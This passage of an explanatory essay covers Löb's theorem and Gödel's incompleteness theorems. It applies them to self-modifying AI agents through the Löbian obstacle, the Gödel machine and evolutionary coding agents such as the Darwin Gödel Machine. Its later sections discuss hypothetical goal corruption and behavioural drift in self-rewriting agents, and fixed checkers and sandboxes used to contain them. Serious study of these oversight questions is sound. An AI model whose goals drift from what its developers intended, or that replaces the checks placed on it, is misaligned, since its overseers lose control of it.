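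PA cannot carry out this argument for all starting numbers at once. The ordinals involved include ω, ω^ω, ω^(ω^ω) and so on, and the first ordinal above all of these is called ε₀. In 1936 Gerhard Gentzen proved that PA is consistent using induction on the ordinals up to ε₀, so PA would prove its own consistency if it could justify that much induction. Laurie Kirby and Jeff Paris showed in 1982 that adding Goodstein's theorem to PA as an axiom also gives a system that proves PA is consistent. By Gödel's second theorem, PA therefore cannot prove Goodstein's theorem if PA is consistent.

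For each particular starting number, such as 3 or 4, PA proves that the sequence reaches 0, but it doesn't prove the general claim that the sequence reaches 0 from every starting number. Similarly, Q proves of each particular number that it is not its own successor, but doesn't prove that no number is its own successor.

We know that Goodstein's theorem is true because it has a proof in set theory. We could not have concluded this from its independence from PA, since a false claim about every input can also be independent of PA.

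### How logicians prove independence

To show that a sentence is independent of some axioms, a logician can describe one model of the axioms in which the sentence holds and another in which it fails. Heck did this for Q, using the natural numbers as one model and the structure containing Caesar as the other. A model in which a true safety property fails must contain non-standard numbers, because the bad step cannot be any of 0, 1, 2 and so on. If the reactor claim is independent, some model of the axioms has the controller entering the bad state, but only at a step that no real controller reaches.

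For strong theories such as ZFC, logicians usually prove relative consistency. They show that if ZFC is consistent, it stays consistent when they add a sentence, and also when they add its negation. The best-known example is the continuum hypothesis, that no infinite set is larger than the set of natural numbers but smaller than the set of real numbers. Gödel showed that adding it to ZFC creates no new contradiction, and Paul Cohen showed the same for its negation in 1963.

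Gödel's and Cohen's techniques do not help with safety properties. Both turn one model of set theory into another without changing its natural numbers, so a program runs the same way in both models, and if the controller is safe in one, it is safe in the other. For a similar reason, as BusyBeaverWiki notes, if ZFC can prove that a machine runs forever, ZF can prove it without the axiom of choice.

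Comparing logical strength works better for statements about programs. The logician shows that T and the claim together prove that T is consistent. If T is consistent, it cannot prove its own consistency, so it cannot prove the claim. Kirby and Paris used this method for Goodstein's theorem, and it also works for the ZFC machine.

This shows only that T cannot prove the claim. To show that the claim is independent of T, the logician must also show that T cannot refute it, and for a safety property that amounts to proving the property true. So anyone who has shown that a safety property is independent already knows that it is true.

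### Why "true but unprovable" depends on trust

Gödel's argument shows that if T is consistent, then G is true and T does not prove it. People often describe G as "true but unprovable", which omits the condition that T is consistent. If T is inconsistent, it proves every sentence, including G. G is then false, because it is true only if T does not prove it.

Anyone who calls G true is therefore relying on T's consistency. Likewise, anyone who claims that the 215-state machine never halts is relying on ZFC's consistency. Mathematicians have good reason to trust ZFC, since they have used it for about a century without finding a contradiction. The Lean proofs add less support than they may seem to, because if ZFC were inconsistent, Lean would be too. The machine would halt, Lean could verify the run, and Lean would then prove both that the machine halts and that it never does. Somebody who seriously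 doubts ZFC therefore has at least as much reason to doubt Lean.

Trust in the consistency of axioms has sometimes been misplaced. When Quine published *Mathematical Logic* in 1940, a reader who believed its axioms were consistent could have constructed a Gödel sentence for them and called it true but unprovable. Two years later, Rosser published a derivation of a contradiction from the axioms, which showed that the sentence was provable and false.

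## Can a formal system vouch for its own proofs?

A proof in T that the reactor is safe convinces only people who trust T. The engineers would therefore like T to prove that its own proofs are trustworthy, starting with the sentence "if T proves that the reactor is safe, then the reactor is safe". Martin Löb showed in 1955 that a system like T proves this sentence only if it already proves that the reactor is safe. This result directly implies Gödel's second incompleteness theorem, that T cannot prove its own consistency if it is consistent.

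### The provability predicate

Proofs have code numbers, so "some number codes a proof of φ in T" is a sentence of arithmetic. Logicians write it as □φ and call □ the provability predicate. Con(T) is then the sentence "not □(0 = 1)".

Löb's and Gödel's arguments need only three facts about □. *The Unprovability of Consistency*, a chapter of the textbook *Logic, Computability, and Incompleteness*, states them as follows, with "A → B" for "if A, then B":

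1. If T proves A, then T proves □A.
2. T proves □(A → B) → (□A → □B).
3. T proves □A → □□A.

The first condition holds because a proof of A has a code number, and T can reproduce the calculation that checks it. The second holds because joining a proof of A → B to a proof of A and adding B as the last line gives a proof of B, and T can prove that this always works. The third restates the first inside T. It says T proves that if A has a proof in T, then so does the statement that A is provable. Verifying this takes about a dozen pages of tedious detail and some induction, which Q lacks, so in this section T contains at least a moderate part of Peano arithmetic's induction.

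### Löb's theorem

Löb's theorem states that if T proves □φ → φ, then T proves φ.

The proof uses a sentence S that amounts to "if I am provable in T, then φ". Gödel's technique of filling a formula's blank with its own code produces such a sentence. Suppose that T proves □φ → φ. Then T proves each of these lines, where "↔" means that each side implies the other:

1. S ↔ (□S → φ), by the construction of S.
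2. □(S → (□S → φ)), from line 1 by the first condition.
3. □S → □(□S → φ), from line 2 by the second condition.
4. □S → (□□S → □φ), from line 3 by the second condition again.
5. □S → □□S, by the third condition.
6. □S → □φ, from lines 4 and 5.
7. □φ → φ, by assumption.
8. □S → φ, from lines 6 and 7.
9. S, from lines 1 and 8.
10. □S, from line 9 by the first condition.
11. φ, from lines 8 and 10.

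The argument resembles Curry's paradox, which concerns the sentence "if this sentence is true, then Santa Claus exists". Suppose the sentence is true. Then its condition is met, so Santa Claus exists. This shows that if the sentence is true, Santa Claus exists, which is what the sentence states. So the sentence is true, and Santa Claus exists. T cannot reproduce this paradox because no formula of arithmetic defines truth for all arithmetic sentences. Arithmetic does have a formula for "provable", but the step from "φ is provable" to φ at line 7 requires an extra assumption, while the step from "φ is true" to φ does not. Löb's theorem shows that T can prove that assumption only when it already proves φ.

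The engineers gain nothing by trying to prove in T the sentence "if T proves that the reactor is safe, then the reactor is safe". If T already proves that the reactor is safe, it also proves this conditional, because a conditional follows from its second half. Otherwise, T does not prove the conditional. The same holds for all sentences of this form, which together make up the reflection schema.

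For each particular number *n*, T can still prove "if *n* codes a proof of φ, then φ". If *n* does code a proof of φ, then T proves φ and therefore the conditional. If it does not, T can prove that by calculation, and the conditional again follows. Gadsby (2025), in *Properties of Selector Proofs*, credits Gödel with noticing this. But T cannot in general prove the single statement "if some number codes a proof of φ, then φ".

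### Gödel's second theorem

Now let φ be 0 = 1. The conditional becomes "if T proves 0 = 1, then 0 = 1". Since T proves that 0 = 1 is false, this conditional is equivalent in T to "T does not prove 0 = 1", which is Con(T). So if T proves Con(T), it also proves the conditional, and by Löb's theorem it proves 0 = 1. A consistent T therefore does not prove Con(T).

Con(T) is the safety property that no number codes a proof of 0 = 1 in T. T proves Con(T) exactly when T is inconsistent. If T proves Con(T), then some number does code a proof of 0 = 1, so the property fails. Conversely, an inconsistent T proves every sentence, including Con(T).

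A proof of Con(T) in T would be poor evidence that T is consistent even without Gödel's theorem, because an inconsistent system proves every statement, including its own consistency. *The Unprovability of Consistency* says the theorem is important for what it implies about other systems. David Hilbert had hoped to prove the consistency of strong theories in a weak one that hardly anyone would doubt. But ZFC can reproduce the proofs of such a weak theory, so if the weak theory proved ZFC consistent, ZFC would prove its own consistency too.

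An engineer who finds a proof in T of "T is consistent" should check the formula before discarding T. *Uniformity of Consistency in Arithmetic and Gödel's Second Incompleteness Theorem* (Grobner, 2026) gives an example of a misleading formula, "*x* is provable in T and *x* is not the sentence 0 = 1". If T is consistent, this is true of exactly the provable sentences. T proves that 0 = 1 does not satisfy it, but only because the formula explicitly excludes 0 = 1. The formula violates the three conditions, so Gödel's theorem does not apply to it. The theorem also does not apply to certain weak arithmetics, which a later section describes.

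### Why T cannot certify its own failures

If the reactor claim has no proof in T, a consistent T cannot prove that fact, so the engineers cannot use such a proof as a reason to stop searching. T can prove that if it were inconsistent, it would prove every sentence, including the reactor claim. T therefore proves "if T does not prove the reactor claim, then T is consistent". If T also proved "T does not prove the reactor claim", it would prove Con(T) and so be inconsistent.

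The same argument works for any sentence, so a consistent T cannot prove that any particular sentence is unprovable in T. Even though T refutes 2 = 1, it cannot prove that 2 = 1 is unprovable in T.

By the first condition, whenever T proves a claim, it also proves that the claim is provable. But a consistent T never proves that a claim is unprovable in T, even when it is. If a theorem prover working in T derived "T does not prove the reactor claim", T would be inconsistent. T would then also prove the reactor claim, but the proof would be worthless because an inconsistent system proves every claim.

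The engineers might try adding the missing ability as the axiom schema "if this system does not prove A, then it proves that it does not prove A". An exercise in *The Unprovability of Consistency* shows that any system of this kind that proves all these sentences also proves its own inconsistency. As shown above, a proof that A is unprovable leads to a proof of A, and the system can prove this too. It therefore proves "if A is not provable, then A is provable", which implies that A is provable. When A is 0 = 1, the system has proved that 0 = 1 is provable, which means that it is inconsistent. So either the system is inconsistent or it proves a false statement about itself.

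To show that a claim is unprovable in T, we have to assume something that T does not prove. For example, we can prove that T does not prove Con(T) if we add Con(T) to T as an axiom. Without that axiom, T proves only that if T is consistent, then T does not prove Con(T). Kirby and Paris likewise relied on the consistency of Peano arithmetic (PA) when they concluded that PA does not prove Goodstein's theorem. So if someone attributes the failed reactor proof to incompleteness, the engineers should ask what that person assumed beyond T. If they doubt that T is consistent, an argument that takes Con(T) as an axiom should not reassure them.

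### A consistent system that proves its own inconsistency

Let U be the system from the previous section, which adds to PA the axiom "the program that searches for a contradiction in PA stops". This axiom amounts to "PA is inconsistent". If PA is consistent, so is U. Every proof in PA is also a proof in U, so U also proves that U itself is inconsistent.

Anyone who believed U would look for a contradiction in PA and never find one. For each particular number, U proves that the number does not code a proof of 0 = 1 in PA. More generally, Grobner shows that if T is consistent and has a moderate amount of induction, adding "T is inconsistent" and every sentence of the form "*n* does not code a proof of 0 = 1 in T" gives a consistent system.

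A proof in T that T is inconsistent therefore does not show that T is inconsistent, because T may be consistent but unsound, like U. To show that T is inconsistent, somebody has to produce an actual derivation of 0 = 1 in T that a proof checker accepts.

Some of U's theorems are reliable even though one of its axioms is false. The table assumes that PA is consistent.

| What U proves | Is it true? | Reason |
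|---|---|---|
| The result of a finite calculation | Yes | U is consistent and can reproduce any calculation |
| A safety property | Yes | U is consistent and refutes every false safety property |
| "Some step reaches the goal" | Not always | U proves that the search for a contradiction in PA stops |
| "For every input, some step reaches the goal" | Not always | The program in the row above may simply ignore its input |
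| That a safety property is false | Not always | U refutes Con(PA), which is true |
| "PA proves φ" | Not always | U proves this for every φ |

The last row matters to anyone who accepts a proof that a safety proof exists in place of the safety proof itself. U proves both "PA proves that the reactor is safe" and "PA proves that the reactor is unsafe", so the engineers can't learn from either theorem whether the reactor is safe. But if U directly proves that the reactor is safe, then the reactor is safe, at least as the axioms describe it.

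U's false axiom yields no new safety theorems, because PA already proves every safety property that U proves. *A classification of incompleteness statements* (Towsner and Walsh, 2025) uses the same pattern of argument for stronger systems. Suppose U proves a safety property P, and let the extended system be PA with the added axiom "P is false". The extended system proves that PA is consistent, since otherwise P would hold. PA refutes every false safety property and can prove this about itself, so the extended system also proves that PA refutes P. But if PA is consistent and refutes P, adding "P is false" to it creates no contradiction. The extended system therefore proves its own consistency. By Gödel's second theorem it is inconsistent, so PA proves P.

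### The second theorem as a statement about safety proofs

Towsner and Walsh restate Gödel's second theorem in terms of Π1-soundness. A system is Π1-sound if every Π1 sentence it proves is true, which means that every safety property it proves holds. In their version, if a program can list the axioms of a sufficiently strong Π1-sound system, then the system cannot prove its own Π1-soundness.

This is equivalent to the usual version because T is Π1-sound exactly when it is consistent. The previous section showed that a consistent T proves only true safety properties, and an inconsistent T proves false ones too. As Gadsby notes, even a weak arithmetic proves that the two conditions are equivalent.

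So whenever the engineers rely on a safety proof in T, they assume something about T that T cannot prove.

The paper's main result concerns second-order arithmetic, which can generalise about sets of numbers as well as numbers. Towsner and Walsh examine eight versions of the theorem in this setting and find that only two hold. The other six fail because of contrived definitions of a system's axioms. One such definition starts with a sound system V and counts a sentence as an axiom if it is an axiom of V *and* V is sound in the relevant sense. Since V is sound, the definition picks out exactly V's axioms. But under this definition the system can prove its own soundness, because either V is sound or there are no axioms, and a system without axioms proves nothing false. This would not help the engineers, because no program can apply a definition that requires it to check whether V is sound.

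### Gentzen's consistency proof

Gödel's second theorem does not rule out proving PA's consistency in another system, and ZFC can prove it easily. The axioms of PA are true of the natural numbers, its rules lead only from truths to truths, and 0 = 1 is false, so PA does not prove 0 = 1. But ZFC assumes far more than PA, so this proof will not persuade anybody who doubts PA.

Gentzen's 1936 proof assumes much less. It assigns an ordinal below ε₀ to each proof in PA and gives a procedure that would turn any proof of a contradiction into another with a smaller ordinal. Repeating the procedure would produce an infinite decreasing sequence of ordinals. No such sequence exists, so PA has no proof of a contradiction. The proof of Goodstein's theorem relies on the same fact about ordinals.

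The proof assumes primitive recursive arithmetic, a simple system for calculating with numbers, in which induction covers only conditions that a calculation can check. It also assumes induction up to ε₀ for such conditions, meaning that if a checkable condition fails for some ordinal below ε₀, then there is a least ordinal for which it fails. For each particular ordinal below ε₀, PA proves that induction works up to that ordinal, but it cannot prove this for all of them at once.

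Gentzen's system proves PA consistent without containing all of PA, which people sometimes claim is impossible. His system does not prove ordinary induction for every formula, which PA has as an axiom schema. PA in turn does not prove induction up to ε₀, so neither system contains the other. Gentzen's system is stronger in another sense, because logicians can translate PA into it but not the reverse.

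Whether the proof is reassuring depends on which kind of induction a person finds more doubtful. The logician Stephen Kleene wrote in 1952 that this was a matter for individual judgement. The mathematician Edward Nelson remained unconvinced, and in 2011 he announced a proof that PA is inconsistent. Daniel Tausk and Terence Tao independently found a fatal error in it. Nelson withdrew the claim but still called the consistency of PA an open problem.

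### Artemov's argument that PA proves its own consistency

In *Serial Properties, Selector Proofs, and the Provability of Consistency*, Artemov (2024) argues that PA can prove its own consistency if we state consistency differently. He replaces the single sentence Con(PA) with an infinite list: "0 does not code a proof of 0 = 1", "1 does not code a proof of 0 = 1", and so on. If PA is consistent, it proves every sentence on the list by calculation. But that takes infinitely many proofs, so Artemov asks for a finite object that covers them all, which he calls a selector proof. It consists of a program that takes any *n* and writes out a PA proof of the corresponding sentence, and a proof in PA that the program always succeeds.

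A question that the computer scientist Moshe Vardi asked Artemov in 2021 provides an example. The system PA^ω is built by adding Con(PA) to PA as an axiom, then adding the consistency of the resulting system, and so on forever. Any proof in PA^ω is finite, so it uses only axioms that were present by some stage. The consistency of the system at that stage is an axiom of PA^ω, so PA^ω proves that this proof does not end in a contradiction. The same method works for every proof in PA^ω, although PA^ω cannot prove Con(PA^ω).

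PA does not have these extra axioms, so Artemov's program uses formulas that define truth instead. No formula of arithmetic defines truth for all sentences, but for each level of complexity, some formula defines truth up to that level. Given a proof in PA, the program finds the most complex formula in it and picks a truth formula that covers that level. PA can then prove that the axioms used are true in this sense, that the rules preserve truth, and that 0 = 1 is not true. The proof therefore does not end in 0 = 1.

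More complex proofs need other truth formulas and more of PA's axioms, so the individual arguments do not combine into a proof of Con(PA). PA proves "for every *n*, PA proves that *n* does not code a proof of 0 = 1". Con(PA) is the same statement without the words "PA proves that", and deriving it would require a form of reflection that PA lacks.

Artemov does not regard this as a shortcoming. He argues that Hilbert also understood a consistency proof as a procedure for examining derivations, together with a proof that the procedure always succeeds. In *Consistency formula is strictly stronger in PA than PA-consistency* (2025), he adds that Con(PA) is too strong to represent consistency. Some models of PA contain non-standard numbers that behave like codes of a proof of a contradiction, so Con(PA) is false in those models, but every sentence on the list is true. In his view, Gödel showed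 only that PA cannot prove the particular formula Con(PA).

Artemov also argues that mathematicians already accept selector proofs. Complete induction, for example, lets someone proving a claim about a number assume it for all smaller numbers. A recipe proves this principle for any given formula, but no single sentence of PA covers every formula. Someone who rejected selector proofs would have to deny that PA proves complete induction. But the comparison is imperfect, because PA does have a single sentence for consistency.

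### Replies to Artemov

An earlier version of the argument started a debate on the Foundations of Mathematics mailing list in 2019. Heck (2019), in *Forward*, objected that non-standard models have no bearing on what Con(PA) means. Con(PA) expresses consistency because it is true of the natural numbers exactly when PA is consistent, just as the usual formalisation of Goldbach's conjecture is true of them exactly when the conjecture holds. Non-standard models matter only to whether PA proves the sentence. If they disqualified Con(PA), they would also disqualify the formal versions of other truths that PA cannot prove, including the reactor claim if it were such a truth.

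Timothy Chow doubted that the idea was new. In a post also titled *Forward* (2019), he pointed out that logicians had long known of similar results. For example, for any finite set of its axioms, ZF proves that the set has a model.

Heck also objected that inconsistent systems pass the same test. A weak part of PA proves "for every *n*, T proves that *n* does not code a proof of 0 = 1" for every T that contains Q, even when T is PA with 0 = 1 added as an axiom. If *n* does not code such a proof, T proves this by calculation. If *n* does code one, T is inconsistent and proves every sentence, including the false sentence that *n* does not code one. Artemov (2019), in *Notes on "Artemov Consistency"*, answered that Heck had analysed a notion he had explicitly rejected in his paper. In a rejoinder under the same title, Heck (2019) maintained that Artemov's proof was just an informal proof of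 the same statement.

Artemov (2026), in *Provability of Consistency*, agrees that a program could use Heck's trick, but rules the trick out by also requiring a selector proof to formalise an informal mathematical argument that shows why no derivation ends in a contradiction. He points out that defenders of Con(PA) also rely on informal judgement when they reject contrived formulas, such as the one that excludes 0 = 1 by name.

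That is a fair reply about what counts as expressing consistency, but the formal part of a selector proof gives engineers who doubt their axioms no reason to trust them. Grobner extends Artemov's construction to ZF and to every system in the language of arithmetic that contains PA and has a computable set of axioms. His theorem does not require the system to be consistent, so it also covers PA with 0 = 1 as an axiom. That system proves both 0 = 1 and its negation, so the program still produces all the required proofs. Only the informal argument fails, because it assumes that the axioms are true.

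Gadsby shows exactly which safety properties have selector proofs, but does not take sides on the philosophical question. PA has a selector proof of a safety property exactly when it proves "if PA is consistent, then the property holds". For Con(PA), this condition is "if PA is consistent, then PA is consistent", which PA trivially proves. PA has no selector proof that PA + Con(PA) is consistent, as Taishi Kurahashi and Morgan Sinclaire independently observed in 2019.

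A selector proof of the reactor claim would still be useful to engineers who already believe that T is consistent. Like an ordinary safety proof, it guarantees the claim only if T is consistent, but some claims have selector proofs and no ordinary ones.

Artemov also concludes that no logical barrier prevents theorem provers and AI systems from verifying themselves. This is plausible for a system that checks derivations one at a time, but such a system can already check whether a derivation ends in 0 = 1 by reading its last line. A system that must accept proofs before reading them, as an agent does when it approves a successor, needs a general guarantee about those proofs, and Löb's theorem limits which such guarantees it can prove.

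## Why can an agent not prove that an equally strong successor is safe?

Suppose the reactor's controller is a program that can write and install its own replacement. Before installing one, it needs a reason to expect that the replacement will keep the reactor out of the bad state. If the replacement will also decide what to do by proving things in T, the controller has to judge proofs that do not exist yet. *Tiling Agents for Self-Modifying AI, and the Löbian Obstacle* (2013), by Eliezer Yudkowsky and Marcello Herreshoff, calls this problem the Löbian obstacle, because Löb's theorem prevents the controller from proving in advance that their conclusions are true.

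### The parent's argument

In this model, an agent takes an action only after proving in a formal theory T that the action meets its goal. Building a successor is an action, so the parent must first prove that it meets the goal. The successor will follow the same rule with the same T.

Some actions, such as writing to a log, make no difference to the goal. Let OK(*b*) be the sentence "if the successor takes action *b*, then either *b* meets the goal or nothing of importance changes". The parent would like to argue as follows:

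1. The successor takes an action *b* only after its proof checker has accepted a proof of OK(*b*) in T. The parent can prove this from the successor's code.
2. So for every *b*, if the successor takes *b*, then □OK(*b*).
3. For every *b*, if □OK(*b*), then OK(*b*).
4. So for every *b*, if the successor takes *b*, then OK(*b*), from lines 2 and 3.
5. So whatever the successor does either meets the goal or changes nothing of importance.
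6. If the successor does nothing, nothing of importance changes. The parent proves this separately.

The argument fails at line 3, which is an instance of the reflection schema for T. By Löb's theorem, T proves "if □OK(*b*), then OK(*b*)" for a particular action *b* only if T already proves OK(*b*). The parent would first have to prove that each action open to the successor is acceptable, and it would then not need line 3.

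The parent cannot rule out even an obviously dangerous action, such as opening every valve, unless the successor's proof search is short enough for the parent to replay in full. Otherwise, the parent would have to prove that the successor will never find a proof that opening every valve is OK, and a consistent T cannot prove that any sentence is unprovable in T.

### What the failure means

The parent cannot prove line 3, but it has found no flaw in the successor and no contradiction in either agent's system. If T is sound, line 3 is true and the successor is acceptable, but T is too weak to prove line 3. If T were inconsistent, it would prove every statement, including line 3, and the parent would approve any successor, even one that opens every valve.

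Engineers who believe that T is sound can go through the six lines themselves and accept the successor. They probably accepted the parent by the same reasoning: it acts only on proofs in T, and what T proves is true. The parent cannot use this reasoning to accept the successor.

For a safety goal, the parent needs only the consistency of T, which is weaker than soundness. If the goal is that the reactor never enters the bad state, OK(*b*) is a safety property, and every safety property that a consistent T proves is true. Adding the axiom Con(T) would therefore let the parent derive line 3. But a consistent T does not prove Con(T) either, so the parent would have to start with a stronger system than its successor's.

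### Why the parent cannot check each proof

The successor could show the parent each proof before acting on it. The parent could then check the proof line by line and conclude OK(*b*) without reflection. But the successor could act only as fast as the parent could read, and a parent that has replaced itself with the successor is no longer running and can't check proofs.

The parent also cannot predict the successor's actions. A chess player who could predict every move of a stronger program would play as well as the program. Yudkowsky and Herreshoff therefore require the parent to reason about the successor's actions only in general terms, as "every action that the successor takes". They call this the Vingean principle, after the novelist Vernor Vinge.

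General reasoning of this kind leaves a gap between what the parent can prove and what it needs to prove. Let φ(*n*) be "the successor's action number *n* is acceptable", and suppose that the successor always acts. The parent can prove "for every *n*, T proves φ(*n*)", because the successor never acts without a proof. But it needs to prove "for every *n*, φ(*n*)", without the words "T proves".

*Paradoxes of rational agency and formal systems that verify their own soundness* (Weaver, 2013) shows that no consistent T always allows this step. The counterexample is the sentence from Heck's objection to Artemov, "for every *n*, T proves that *n* does not code a proof of 0 = 1". T proves this sentence, but dropping the words "T proves that" from it would give Con(T).

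Weaver is troubled by the case in which an agent can prove every instance of a claim, has also proved that every instance is provable, and still cannot act. Weaver sees nothing worrying in a system that merely proves every instance but not the general claim, as Peano arithmetic does with Goodstein's theorem. For example, a computer can check for each *n* whether the first *n* digits of π contain 100 nines in a row, but even if they never do, there may be no general reason why.

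### Weaver's complaint

Weaver's paper, a response to Yudkowsky and Herreshoff, describes a machine M whose designers permit it to perform some action once it has verified a sentence A. M builds an assistant that reasons in the same system, and the assistant reports that it has proved A. M knows that the assistant reasons correctly within the system, but it can conclude only that A is provable. To act, M has to fetch the proof and check every line, although it already knows that the proof will pass.

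M can get into the same position alone if it finds a short proof that A has a proof, but the proof of A itself is too long for any computer to write out. As Weaver puts it, M "cannot even trust itself".

A simple remedy for both cases is to let M act on a proof of "T proves A" as well as on a proof of A. This doesn't help when M has proved "for every *n*, T proves φ(*n*)" and needs "for every *n*, φ(*n*)". It also fails when M has proved "either A is true or T proves A". Both halves seem to justify the action, but M may be unable to prove either one.

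Weaver also considers ignoring the words "T proves" wherever they occur, but rejects the idea because it can turn truths into falsehoods. Peano arithmetic (PA) proves "if PA proves that PA is consistent, then 0 = 1 is provable in PA". Without the references to provability, this becomes "if PA is consistent, then 0 = 1", which is equivalent to "PA is inconsistent".

Even the simple remedy makes M depend on more than consistency. If M reasoned in U, the consistent system that proves its own inconsistency, M could prove "U proves A" for every A. The remedy would then permit M to do anything.

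### Stronger parents and weaker successors

A parent can approve a successor that uses a weaker system. Let T₁ be T with Con(T) as an extra axiom, let T₂ be T₁ with Con(T₁), and so on. A parent that reasons in T₃ can prove that T₂ is consistent, so it can prove line 3 for a successor that reasons in T₂, as long as the goal is a safety property. For other goals, Con(T₂) is not enough, and the parent needs axioms that guarantee the truth of more of what T₂ proves.

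The successor can approve an agent that reasons in T₁, which can approve one that reasons in T. That last agent cannot approve another that reasons in T, so the chain ends after three replacements.

Starting from a stronger system allows more replacements, but still only finitely many. A parent could reason in a system that contains all the axioms Con(T), Con(T₁), Con(T₂) and so on, which proves that each T*ₙ* is consistent. But the parent has to choose a particular *n* for its successor, and if it chooses a million, at most a million further replacements can follow along this sequence. Logicians can extend the sequence of systems further and measure their strength with infinite ordinals, but ordinals cannot decrease forever, so every such chain is finite.

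Each replacement can also prove less than the agent before it. For example, T₃ proves that a program searching for a contradiction in T₂ never stops, but T₂, if consistent, does not. Someone who wants an agent to improve itself would hope for each replacement to prove more. But a parent that reasons in T cannot approve a stronger successor on these general grounds either, because the successor would act on every proof in T and on additional ones.

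### Do real agents need such proofs?

People trust colleagues who reason as they do, and they use conclusions whose details they have forgotten. They do not rely only on proofs in a fixed formal system, so Löb's theorem does not apply to them. Their success suggests that an agent could also work without such proofs.

The usual reply is that this sort of trust isn't reliable enough. An agent that improves itself might make a billion small changes. If each one had a one-in-a-million chance of corrupting the agent's goals, we should expect about a thousand corruptions. For a 99% chance of avoiding them all, the risk per change would have to be about one in a hundred billion, if the risks were independent. Ordinary human judgement is nowhere near that reliable, and formal proof is the best-known way to approach that level. But the calculation assumes that nobody notices and reverses a bad change,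 and a mistake in the axioms used for the proofs could affect all billion changes at once.

Software verification experts might suggest a fixed, trusted checker that accepts a change only with a proof that the new code is safe. The agent could choose code that is easy to analyse, for example by sorting the possible states of the world into finitely many groups and listing every move between groups that the code might allow. A computer can then check all the possibilities, and this technique already works on quite complex programs. Some safe changes would have no proof, but the agent could pick others that do.

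This works as long as someone can prove directly what the new code will do. Löb's theorem matters when the new code will itself design later code, using methods nobody has invented yet. The proof must then argue that later versions are safe *because* each version approves only safe ones. This general reasoning fails at line 3.

A fixed checker can still avoid the obstacle if the agent never has to justify it. The engineers could require every version to leave the checker in place and submit each action to it. The agent can prove that a rewrite meets this requirement without proving that T is sound, because the engineers are the ones who trust T. However, the agent can then never replace the checker with a better one, and the engineers would have to extend the rule to cover any separate machine the agent builds. These drawbacks seem acceptable for a controller with a limited job.

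A more basic objection is that real AI systems are not theorem provers. Language models choose actions without proving anything about them, and Löb's theorem does not directly apply to a system that does not treat proof as permission to act. Yudkowsky and Herreshoff do not claim that the difficulty will block AI development. Fallenstein and Soares (2014), in *Problems of self-reference in self-improving space-time embedded intelligence*, study a logical model in which the obstacle prevents an agent from justifying "even obviously safe rewrites", and argue that the problem matters beyond their formalism. An agent that relies on rules of thumb also needs some reason to expect that a successor with similar rules will choose well. But the theorem does not show that such a reason is impossible to find, so the argument for a wider obstacle rests on analogy and is much weaker than the argument about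 provers.

### Schmidhuber's Gödel machine

*Gödel Machines* (Schmidhuber, 2003), published ten years before the obstacle was named, describes a program that rewrites itself only when it can prove that the rewrite is worthwhile. One part interacts with the outside world, while another searches for proofs. The axioms describe the hardware, the program's initial code, the rewards and whatever the designers know about the environment. The program aims to maximise its utility, typically the total reward it can expect over its remaining lifetime.

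The searcher tries out candidate programs, each paired with a proof. It can extend a proof only by adding an axiom, applying an inference rule or recording an observation of the machine's own state, so it cannot insert an invalid step. When the searcher proves that switching to the candidate now gives higher utility than continuing the search, the machine switches. The candidate may overwrite everything, including the proof searcher.

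Schmidhuber calls every approved rewrite globally optimal because the alternative, continuing the search, includes the chance of finding a better rewrite later. His theorem assumes that the axioms are consistent. That assumption is too weak, because a consistent system with a false axiom, for example about a reactor's temperature sensor, could still prove that a harmful rewrite is useful.

Schmidhuber acknowledges that even with unlimited computing power, the machine must ignore improvements whose benefit it cannot prove. He thinks this should not worry us because humans could not do much without a proof either. But he underestimates testing, which can give people good reason to adopt a change even when they cannot prove its benefit.

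The Löbian obstacle is a more specific problem for the design. Schmidhuber suggests that it may be easy to prove that doubling the speed of part of the proof searcher is worth the short interruption. The natural argument is that the faster machine will find useful rewrites sooner. This argument assumes that what the new searcher proves is true, because the faster machine will adopt a rewrite when it has proved the rewrite useful. If the new searcher uses the same axioms, the current one cannot prove that assumption in general.

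### Replacing proofs with tests

*Hyper Algorithm Design Agent* (2026) remarks that the Gödel machine had no feasible implementation until powerful language-model agents appeared. The systems that followed kept the name but did not require proofs. In *Darwin Gödel Machine*, Zhang, Hu and colleagues (2025) argue that it is impossible in practice to prove that most changes are beneficial. For example, a new testing tool might help one coding agent and confuse another, depending on how developers trained the underlying model.

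The system starts with one coding agent, which consists of a language model and the Python code that lets it run commands and edit files. The model never changes. In each round, the system picks an agent from an archive, favouring those with high scores and few offspring. The chosen agent studies logs of its test runs, proposes a new feature and adds it to its code. The new version then attempts a set of programming tasks. It joins the archive if it runs and can still edit code, even if it scores worse than its parent.

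Schmidhuber's machine could never adopt a change known to be harmful, whereas the Darwin Gödel Machine keeps versions with such changes in an archive because their descendants may do better. Two of the best agent's ancestors scored lower than their parents. Over 80 rounds, the best score rose from 20.0% to 50.0% on SWE-bench, a set of real software problems. On Polyglot, which covers several programming languages, it rose from 14.2% to 30.7%. Variants without the archive, or with a fixed agent making all the changes, did worse.

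The improvements also held with another model. When Zhang and colleagues replaced Claude 3.5 Sonnet, the model used in the search, with Claude 3.7 Sonnet, the original agent solved 19.0% of the SWE-bench tasks and the evolved agent solved 59.5%.

These tests measure coding ability, and it is an assumption that agents that code better will also be better at improving themselves. Good scores don't establish safety either, because test runs always leave some cases unchecked. Zhang and colleagues warn that if the benchmarks omit safety, repeated rewriting could make an agent's behaviour drift further from what people intended. They ran the agents in isolated environments with time limits, monitored the changes and found no harmful behaviour. The agents also had no control over the program that manages the archive and selects parents, so the system had a fixed part that it did not have to justify.

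Wang, Piękos, Schmidhuber and colleagues (2026), in *Huxley-Gödel Machine*, found that an agent's own test score only weakly predicts how good its descendants will be. Their system instead scores an agent by the combined share of tests passed by it and all its descendants so far. In experiments on 60 SWE-bench tasks, this measure had a correlation of 0.78 with the descendants' best result, compared with 0.29 for the Darwin Gödel Machine's measure. To avoid circularity, the comparison left out the test results most directly tied to the outcome being predicted.

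They also proved that a machine with access to the true expected performance of an agent's best future descendant could reproduce the Gödel machine's decisions. The proof assumes that only the final agent's performance matters, that tests are repeatable and that searching for proofs uses no resources. No real system has this information, for the same reason that the parent could not foresee its successor's actions. The Huxley-Gödel Machine instead estimates this performance from existing descendants.

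The table compares the two machines with SICA, an earlier self-improving coding agent. All three started from the same agent, which solved 40.0% of the SWE-bench tasks and 20.3% of the Polyglot tasks, and each had a budget of 800 task evaluations.

| System | SWE-bench, 60 tasks | Processor-hours | Polyglot | Processor-hours |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SICA | 50.0% | Did not finish | 25.4% | 572 |
| Darwin Gödel Machine | 53.3% | 1,231 | 27.1% | 2,385 |
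| Huxley-Gödel Machine | 56.7% | 517 | 30.5% | 347 |

The gap between 53.3% and 56.7% is two of the 60 tasks, so the saving in computing time is the clearer result. In a larger run on all 500 tasks of the benchmark's verified version, the Huxley-Gödel Machine raised an agent's score from 53.2% to 61.4%.
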